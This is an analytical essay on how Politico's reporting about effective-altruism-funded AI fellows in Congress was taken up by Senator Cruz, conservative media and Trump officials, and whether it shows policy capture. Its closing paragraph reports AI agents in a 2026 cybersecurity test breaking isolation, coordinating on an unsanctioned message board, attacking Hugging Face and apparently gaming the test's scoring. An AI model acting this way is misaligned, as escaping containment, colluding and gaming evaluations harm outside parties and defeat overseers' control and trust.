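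The conservative Daily Caller News Foundation credited Politico throughout and printed Levine's denial that Open Philanthropy played a role in screening or placing fellows. It added party politics to the story by calling the funder "left-wing" and reporting that Moskovitz and Tuna had given overwhelmingly to Democrats. The donations were relevant background, but two of the three senators the outlet named as Schumer's partners on AI were Republicans.

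Kennedy's New York Post headline in March 2024 described the movement as "secretly placing followers" at the heart of Biden's White House. "Secretly" is no fairer than Lazzaro's "covertly". But Cruz used this version when he described the placements, and by July he had combined the corporate funder, the Democratic administration and the movement with followers into one accusation.

Axios' *Ted Cruz probes tech money funding Biden AI staff* (2024), the first report on the July letters, did not mention effective altruism. It described the subject as technology moguls' money and used Schmidt as its example.

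### The end of the order, and Cruz's other campaigns

Cruz wrote in July that his staff had already contacted NSF about the issue and had heard nothing back. Axios noted that the letters could start a lengthy investigation if Republicans won the Senate in November 2024. They won, and Cruz became the committee's chairman, but President Trump revoked the executive order Cruz had been investigating on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025. The letters probably had little to do with the revocation, since conservatives had been organising against the order since at least January 2024.

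Some of Cruz's other work looks similar but shows no similar sign of deriving from Bordelon's reporting. In late 2024 he asked the Justice Department to examine whether the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British nonprofit, should have registered as a foreign agent. Open Philanthropy had funded the Centre, which gave Cruz an obvious opening to bring up effective altruism, but he complained about Europeans instead in the Senate Commerce Committee's announcement, *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024). He accused the Centre of focusing on "left-wing social policy" because it listed unemployment and inequality among the risks of AI, whereas in the capture narrative, groups like the Centre distract lawmakers from those problems.

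In 2025 Cruz led the push to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. The Texas Tribune (2025) reported that the proposal made a $500 million infrastructure fund available only to states that agreed. His argument that AI rules protect incumbents and hold back innovation would fit that campaign, but so would a general dislike of regulation, which would not depend on Politico's reporting.

### The Washington Examiner and chip exports

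Conservative outlets continued to add to the story after the order was revoked. Fox News' 2025 story *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force* presented Matheny, who had been out of government for three years, as a possible obstacle to Trump's AI agenda.

In November 2025, Robert Schmad of the Washington Examiner wrote about Horizon and export controls on advanced chips. Many effective altruists support the controls because they don't want China's military to have the most capable AI. Horizon's profiles described one fellow on the House Foreign Affairs Committee as "supporting export controls". Another had studied the controls at the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers them. Both had received offers to stay in government.

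Schmad's most interesting case was Jim Banks, a Republican senator from Indiana who had hosted a Horizon fellow. In August 2025 Banks introduced the GAIN AI Act, a bill to give American customers priority over foreign ones for the best chips, and legislators later folded it into the Senate's defence bill. His office did not answer when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped shape the GAIN AI Act. While the fellow was there, Banks's office had also worked with Elizabeth Warren's office to draft letters about the chipmaker Nvidia's dealings with China. The timing suggests the fellow may have had some influence, but national security hawks favour export controls for their own reasons, and Banks may have asked for a fellow because he was already interested in the subject. A person close to Horizon told the Examiner that fellows disagreed about export controls and that some were sceptical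 of effective altruism.

The profiles are more specific evidence about fellows' work than the job descriptions available in 2023, but the Examiner took its charge of a conflict of interest from Bordelon's October 2023 article. It repeated Stretton's words, including the square brackets, without naming Politico in the text. Stretton had been talking about fellows in Congress during the argument over licensing, while the Examiner's article was about chips.

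In April 2026, the Washington Examiner reported on Matheny, Ben Buchanan and CSET, and quoted Cruz's sentence about the "reasonable concerns" over AI fellows. Cruz had attributed those concerns to critics and cited Bordelon's article in a footnote, but the Examiner gave its readers only the senator's words. A charge that began with a few of Bordelon's interviewees was being repeated, two and a half years later, on a senator's authority.

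Buchanan's case also fit Cruz's description poorly, because Cruz had written about outside organisations that pay the salaries of government staff, and in his case the government reimbursed Georgetown. The remaining link to Anthropic was through CSET, where Buchanan had worked. CSET got almost all its money from Open Philanthropy, whose main donor had invested in Anthropic. Buchanan then helped design the chip controls, which Anthropic later asked the Trump administration to keep. Buchanan replied that he had followed every legal and ethics rule and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". He added that Trump had also used the IPA to hire AI experts. The Examiner itself acknowledged that donors often support people who already agree with them.

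The accusation also spread to journalism. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*, published in November 2025, mentioned a $1 million Open Philanthropy grant to The Argument, a centre-left outlet, and listed some of the outlet's headlines critical of AI. In May 2026 the New York Post's *Cult-like Effective Altruism spreads message with 80 journalists* went much further, accusing the movement of having "embedded" the journalists in mainstream newsrooms. A blogger sympathetic to effective altruism, who thought nearly every sentence of the Post's story was wrong, replied with *The New York Post Releases the Most Idiotic Hitpiece*. The Post's story resembles the one about Senate fellows, with newsrooms in place of Senate offices, but that resemblance alone doesn't show that Politico was its source.

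### The Trump administration's attacks in September 2026

In September 2026, the leaders of several AI companies, including Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development after AI agents had hacked outside companies. Trump rejected the idea and called the fear of AI a hoax. His officials then attacked effective altruism by name.

*This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reported that the Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" and that Emil Michael, one of its under secretaries, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. David Sacks, the Trump adviser, spoke of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included organisations linked to effective altruism and was pushing for tougher regulation. His was the closest of that month's attacks to the capture narrative because it described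 a network with a policy goal. The posts were part of a wider campaign of pro-AI memes, which *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) covered.

A more detailed memo circulated in the White House the following week. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*, reported that a Trump political adviser from outside the White House had written it. The memo said that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline". Under the label "The Anthropic knot", it tied the movement to Amodei, his sister Daniela and her husband, Holden Karnofsky, who once ran Open Philanthropy. Bordelon had reported on these ties in 2023, but Open Philanthropy had disclosed the family connection in 2017 and many journalists had written about it since, so the adviser could have learned of it from many other sources.

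By this point the argument had changed considerably. Raji had worried that safety rules would entrench Anthropic and OpenAI, and Cruz had accused AI companies of an anti-competitive agenda. The memo presented Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as a believer and his warnings as the offence. Much of it was cultural, with complaints that the movement puts "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families". It also brought up abortion and veganism, without tying either to Amodei, but did not mention the fellows in Senate offices.

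Anthropic has tried to distance itself somewhat from effective altruism. Daniela Amodei told Wired in 2025, "I don't identify with that terminology." Trump's allies criticized the movement, and so did a Democratic donor with money in an AI company, who told Curi and Caputo that what effective altruists believe is "crazy" and dangerous.

In *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, Beatrice Nolan and Forlini (2026) interpreted the attacks as an attempt to discredit public worry about AI before it led to legislation. If so, the attempt was not obviously working. They cited a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity, and hostility to AI seemed to them to have grown since the campaign began.

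## Was the reporting fair, and does it show capture?

Few critics of Bordelon's articles disputed the grants or placements. They mostly disliked how he described them, and some thought he had ignored much larger sums on the other side.

### Tone and standards of proof

Effective altruists who discussed the October article online complained that Bordelon demanded less proof from the movement's critics than from its defenders. For example, Venkatasubramanian mocked talk of "Terminator, blah blah blah" and asked what the predictions were based on and how likely they were. Bordelon did not describe any of the extensive writing on those questions by people in the movement.

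The complaint has some merit. In *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, the two independent AI researchers who discuss whether the danger is real, Raji and Venkatasubramanian, are both sceptics. Apart from Senator Romney, the people on the other side are funders, grantees or their spokesmen. Like Lazzaro, Bordelon seems to have wrongly described the IPA as covering fellows on Capitol Hill.

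But the conflict-of-interest question doesn't depend on whether the danger is real. Someone could believe AI might kill everyone and still think a foundation with family ties to Anthropic shouldn't pay Senate staff who work on AI. Others in the same online discussion made this point, and thought it reasonable to ask about the investments, the board seats and the marriage. One of them guessed that other industries and their foundations would look about as bad if anyone checked.

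Bordelon also gave the defence a fair amount of room. He found an August 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider people who shared its interest in catastrophic risks, which was awkward for Horizon because it said it did not screen for such beliefs. But he also quoted the part that helped Horizon, about valuing "ideological diversity" and not expecting any particular worldview. He printed a reply from Senator Young's office that its fellow worked on biosecurity and had "limited involvement in AI policymaking". A reporter writing a pure hit piece would probably have left out that quotation and the reply.

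### Was the fear a fringe one?

Patrick Collison of Stripe objected to the December article on the culture clash. He thought it treated a concern as fringe when the leaders of the top AI labs and much of the public shared it.

He was right about who shared it. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* (2026) recounts that in May 2023 Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. As for the public, *Once You See the Big Tech Bias*, an attack on Bordelon in The Technoskeptic, a magazine wary of new technology, cites 83% as the share of Americans who believed AI could lead to a catastrophic accident.

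The best answer to Collison is that the lab leaders' agreement can't reassure anyone who already suspects the labs. On the critics' theory, Altman has good reason to call his product dangerous if that leads to a licence his rivals can't get. The statement also wasn't independent of the network, because its organiser, the Center for AI Safety, had received $5.2 million from Open Philanthropy. Public opinion is harder for the critics to explain, because a foundation can't frighten most of a country by paying for fellows in Senate offices. Still, a catastrophic accident is a much milder idea than extinction, and people can fear one without wanting Congress to deal with it first. Collison's objection is therefore a good reply to the talk of a cult, but it doesn't address the conflict of interest.

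### The money on the other side

In February 2024, in *AI doomsayers funded by billionaires ramp up lobbying*, Bordelon reported that the Center for AI Policy and the Center for AI Safety had each spent close to $100,000 on lobbying in the last quarter of 2023. The Technoskeptic thought it absurd to worry about such sums without mentioning the industry's. Its calculation went like this:

1. Two groups spending $100,000 a quarter would spend $800,000 in a year.
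2. The Future of Life Institute spent perhaps another $150,000 in 2023, which makes $950,000.
3. Organisations that lobbied on AI spent $957 million in 2023, or about 1,000 times as much.
4. Even if only a fifth of that went on AI, the ratio would still be about 200 to one.

The $957 million figure is real, but it includes lobbying on issues other than AI. It comes from OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that tracks money in politics, and CNBC published it three weeks before Bordelon's article. OpenSecrets counts an organisation if it mentions AI in its disclosure forms, which give only a total. Public Citizen's *Artificial Intelligence Lobbyists Descend on Washington DC* explains that the figure covers what these organisations spent lobbying the federal government "on all issues". Visa, for example, began to mention AI in 2023, so the figure would include everything it spent lobbying on card fees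 that year. Henshall (2024) pointed out in *Who is spending the most lobbying on AI policy?* that nobody can extract the amount spent on AI lobbying from the forms.

The Technoskeptic also attributed the whole sum to people who want AI left unregulated, but the organisations that lobbied on AI in 2023 included the AFL-CIO, the NAACP, MIT and the two safety groups. According to Public Citizen, corporate interests hired 85% of the AI lobbyists that year, but technology companies hired only about 20%.

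The one-fifth is a guess, and Meta's spending shows why a better estimate is hard to make. Meta spent $7.64 million on lobbying in the first quarter of 2024, according to Transformer's *Meet Meta's AI lobbying army*. It spent $315,000 of that on outside firms that lobbied on AI for it and about $6.7 million on its own staff, who worked on AI for an unknown share of their time. Its AI lobbying could therefore have cost anything from roughly $315,000 to $7 million. Even the low figure is more than the two safety groups together spent in the previous quarter, so The Technoskeptic was surely right about which side spent more on lobbying.

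A closer comparison uses organisations with a more direct interest in AI rules. OpenAI spent $260,000 on lobbying in 2023 and Andreessen Horowitz spent $950,000, according to Axios' *2024 tech lobbying in review* (2025). Together that is about six times what the two safety groups spent that year, because they registered their first lobbyists only late in the year. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which was itself on the side being outspent, told Henshall that big technology companies outspent civil society and academia by five or ten to one. The comparison is still rough, because OpenAI was hardly the safety groups' opponent on licensing, which Altman was asking Congress for in 2023.

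None of these ratios covers Bordelon's main subject. Lobbying, in the legal sense, means talking to officials about specific laws or rules, so a grant to RAND or a fellow's salary does not appear in the disclosures. Adding even one such item turns the ratio round:

| Comparison for 2023 | Industry side | Safety side | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All lobbying by organisations that mentioned AI, against safety groups | $957 million | $950,000, partly projected | 1,000 to 1 |
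| One-fifth of that lobbying, against safety groups | $191 million | $950,000, partly projected | 200 to 1 |
| Lobbying by OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz, against two safety groups | $1.21 million | about $200,000 | 6 to 1 |
| The same two companies' lobbying, against Open Philanthropy's grants to RAND | $1.21 million | more than $15 million | 1 to 12 |

The last row isn't a fair comparison either. RAND spends its grants on research, much of it about biosecurity, and companies also pay for influence in ways that don't appear on lobbying forms. For example, Shaw (2026) reported in *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* that a technology industry nonprofit flew a dozen congressional aides to Austin in 2026 to meet executives and lobbyists from Google, Nvidia, Dell and other companies.

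One of Bordelon's interviewees in *DC vs. Silicon Valley* called the money "overwhelmingly lopsided" in the movement's favour. That can also be true, because the remark was about AI fellows and staff, not lobbying. A sentence on the industry's lobbying would have improved the February article. But given what else Bordelon wrote, The Technoskeptic's suggestion that he might have been hiding the industry's influence from readers is unfair.

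### The industry's own fellows and lobbyists

Less than two months after the October article, Bordelon also reported, in *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* (2023), that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were helping to pay for six new AI fellows in Congress. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), a large scientific society, ran the programme. Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who still advised the company's chief executive as well as OpenAI, had suggested it to the head of the AAAS at a dinner in July. He then wrote to friends who ran technology companies to ask for money. The fellows were at work by October.

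The companies supplied about 35% of the funding and, according to the AAAS, had no say in who got the posts or where they went. Heinrich and Rounds, who already had Horizon fellows, each took a fellow from this programme too. Horizon, an Open Philanthropy grantee, put $150,000 into the programme, so it and OpenAI were helping to pay for the same fellows.

Tim Stretton, the watchdog who had objected to Horizon, also called the AAAS programme's funding a conflict of interest. The charge fits this programme better than it fits Horizon, because the money came from companies with AI products to sell. Bordelon was no less critical of these companies, and wrote that the programme was "covered with AI industry fingerprints". He also reported that the Congressional Black Caucus Foundation had fellows sponsored by Google and Facebook. Zach Graves, of the Foundation for American Innovation, thought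 those sponsorships were probably legal but "almost certainly" unethical. As the commenter had guessed, Horizon doesn't look unusually bad beside these arrangements.

Bordelon also explained why offices accept such people. Congress closed its own technology advisory office in 1995 and pays too little to keep experts. An aide to Senator Ron Wyden told him that more money for staff would reduce the need for fellowships. Travis Moore, who founded the TechCongress fellowship, recalled that as a congressional aide he once had to ask a big technology company to explain a bill to him. Without fellows, an office may get its advice from lobbyists.

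The 12 May 2024 article, *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*, was about a loose campaign led by IBM and Meta that included Nvidia, Andreessen Horowitz, some smaller startups and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch. Its members argued that AI was a business opportunity more than a danger, and that strict safety rules would help China. Representative Ted Lieu, a Democrat who had said in 2023 that advanced AI left him "freaked out", told Bordelon that he would need to know the specific threat before he could legislate. Jay Obernolte, the Republican chairman of the House AI task force, called licensing "the wrong path". Even Senator Young, who had taken a Horizon fellow, thought the government's existing steps were mostly appropriate.

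Some effective altruists replied that Bordelon treated industry lobbying as normal and philanthropy as sinister. The article on the AAAS is hard to reconcile with that criticism, but the headlines support it slightly. In them, the philanthropists "took over Washington", while IBM and Meta only gained the upper hand.

The two headlines are also hard to reconcile. A network that controlled Washington's AI policy in October 2023 would be unlikely to lose the argument by the following May. The October headline probably overstated the network's control, and Bordelon's text was more careful. The industry's apparent success calls for the same caution. Lieu changed his tone after the lobbying began, but he may have just thought about the issue more, as Romney may have been frightened of AI before he heard from RAND.

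### Did the network have access?

Showing access requires only evidence of placements, meetings and documents that reached officials, and Bordelon had plenty of all three. Besides the placements and Alstott's licensing plan, he described pictures from inside the closed Senate forum of September 2023 that showed at least two Horizon fellows, from the offices of Senators Rounds and Heinrich. The Senate Commerce Committee later hired its Horizon fellow full-time.

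Many other people had access too. Public Citizen counted 2,136 individual lobbyists who worked on AI in 2023, compared with Horizon's dozen or so fellows. The head count exaggerates the difference, because a fellow is in the office every day while a lobbyist gets half an hour. But lobbyists and academics thought in 2024 that Congress was hearing mostly from people tied to the industry, according to ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress*.

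Access has since shifted further towards investors. Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen Horowitz’s Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy* (2026) reports that when top White House officials and senior Republican aides are considering moves that could affect technology companies' AI plans, the firm is regularly the first outsider they call.

### Did it change the agenda?

Showing capture requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without the money. Someone could, for instance, compare AI bills and hearings from Senate offices that got a Horizon fellow with those from similar offices that didn't, before and after the fellows arrived. Neither Bordelon nor his critics made such a comparison. The evidence is mostly timing, which is a poor guide because ChatGPT had come out in November 2022 and the heads of the AI companies were giving Congress their own warnings.

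The executive order is the strongest example of possible influence. If RAND supplied draft text for the reporting rule, as Bordelon reported, RAND probably affected at least the details. It is harder to say whether Biden would have ordered some kind of reporting anyway.

Later events suggest that politicians can arrive at similar ideas without the network. In 2026, the Trump White House was considering an order that would require government testing and approval before companies released new models, according to a press report republished by Encode, an advocacy group. Kevin Hassett, one of Trump's economic advisers, compared this to the approval of a new drug. Officials were worried about the threat that new models posed to cybersecurity. The administration was publicly hostile to effective altruism that same year, so it probably didn't get the idea from Horizon fellows, though this doesn't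 show where Blumenthal got his in 2023.

### Did it capture policy for AI companies?

Showing capture would require a rule that benefited the companies at the public's expense and a reason to think the network brought it about. Intent would make the charge more serious, but a rule with that effect would be bad enough without it.

The ties are well documented and go beyond money and marriage. When Bordelon wrote, Luke Muehlhauser ran Open Philanthropy's work on AI policy and was one of Anthropic's four board members, though the foundation said he had no financial interest in the company. In 2016, Altman led a $50 million investment in Asana, Moskovitz's software company.

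The case for capture lacks a rule that served the supposed beneficiaries. Congress never passed the licensing plan. The order's reporting requirement applied to those same beneficiaries and lasted less than fifteen months. According to Public Citizen, Congress had still not regulated AI in any meaningful way by early 2026. That June, Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released a framework for frontier models, but Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap* describes it as a draft.

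If anyone captured Congress, it was more likely the companies that wanted no new rules than the effective altruists. Lawmakers and lobbyists told ABC News that the industry's campaign had succeeded, and cited the lack of progress on any AI bill. But this is weak evidence, because most bills fail in Congress even without industry opposition.

People also disagree about what the network was supposedly trying to achieve by capturing policy. Gizmodo's *The AI Industry Has a Not So Secret Weapon* (2024) cited Politico's reporting but described the advisers as promoting "light touch" regulation, which is nearly the opposite of licensing. A company could sensibly want a licence that keeps out rivals and also want Congress to ignore copyright and privacy, so The Technoskeptic was too quick to mock the capture theory for saying that companies both want and don't want regulation. The theory would still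 need evidence that the capture happened.

Moskovitz moved his Anthropic stake to his charity in 2025, which makes a personal financial motive less plausible and fits what he had told Bordelon about the returns. The conflict of interest remains, though, because the charity has more to give away if Anthropic does well.

That institutional conflict is probably growing. Coefficient Giving, as Open Philanthropy is now called, is a favourite of Anthropic's executives, and Semafor expected it to be one of the two main channels for giving by people made rich by AI share offerings (*Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). Nan Ransohoff of Stripe estimated that the Anthropic and OpenAI offerings would create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. Even a small part of that would be far larger than Moskovitz's stake of about $500 million. Donors may sell their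 shares before they give, which would reduce the conflict, but Stretton's objection is still stronger now than when he made it.

Some people who fear AI also dislike these ties. In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, published in November 2026, Connor Williams argued that the movement was too close to AI companies and too willing to see AI take charge of the future. In 2023, Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, complained that many of the movement's institutions would not fund public campaigns for a pause because they might lose influence with the companies. Raji feared that the network would get strict rules that protected Anthropic, whereas Williams and Elmore fear that it will be too soft on the company. The same marriage and shares could lead to either outcome, so we can't tell from the ties alone which one to expect.

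### How well has "speculative" aged?

Venkatasubramanian called the movement's fears "speculative science fiction" in October 2023. The word covered several different dangers, and they have not fared alike.

The sceptics have some support on biological weapons. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of tasks. Unlike the studies that 1a3orn criticised, the trial had a proper comparison group. But it tested novices, so it doesn't show how much a trained biologist would gain, and the models are now more than a year old.

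"Speculative" is no longer a good description of the risk that AI systems will act against their makers' wishes. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), by the independent evaluator METR, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. The incident was far less serious than human extinction, which is as speculative as it was in 2023. But it would have been sensible for a senator to ask a Horizon fellow that year whether AI agents might one day escape their test environment and attack another company.
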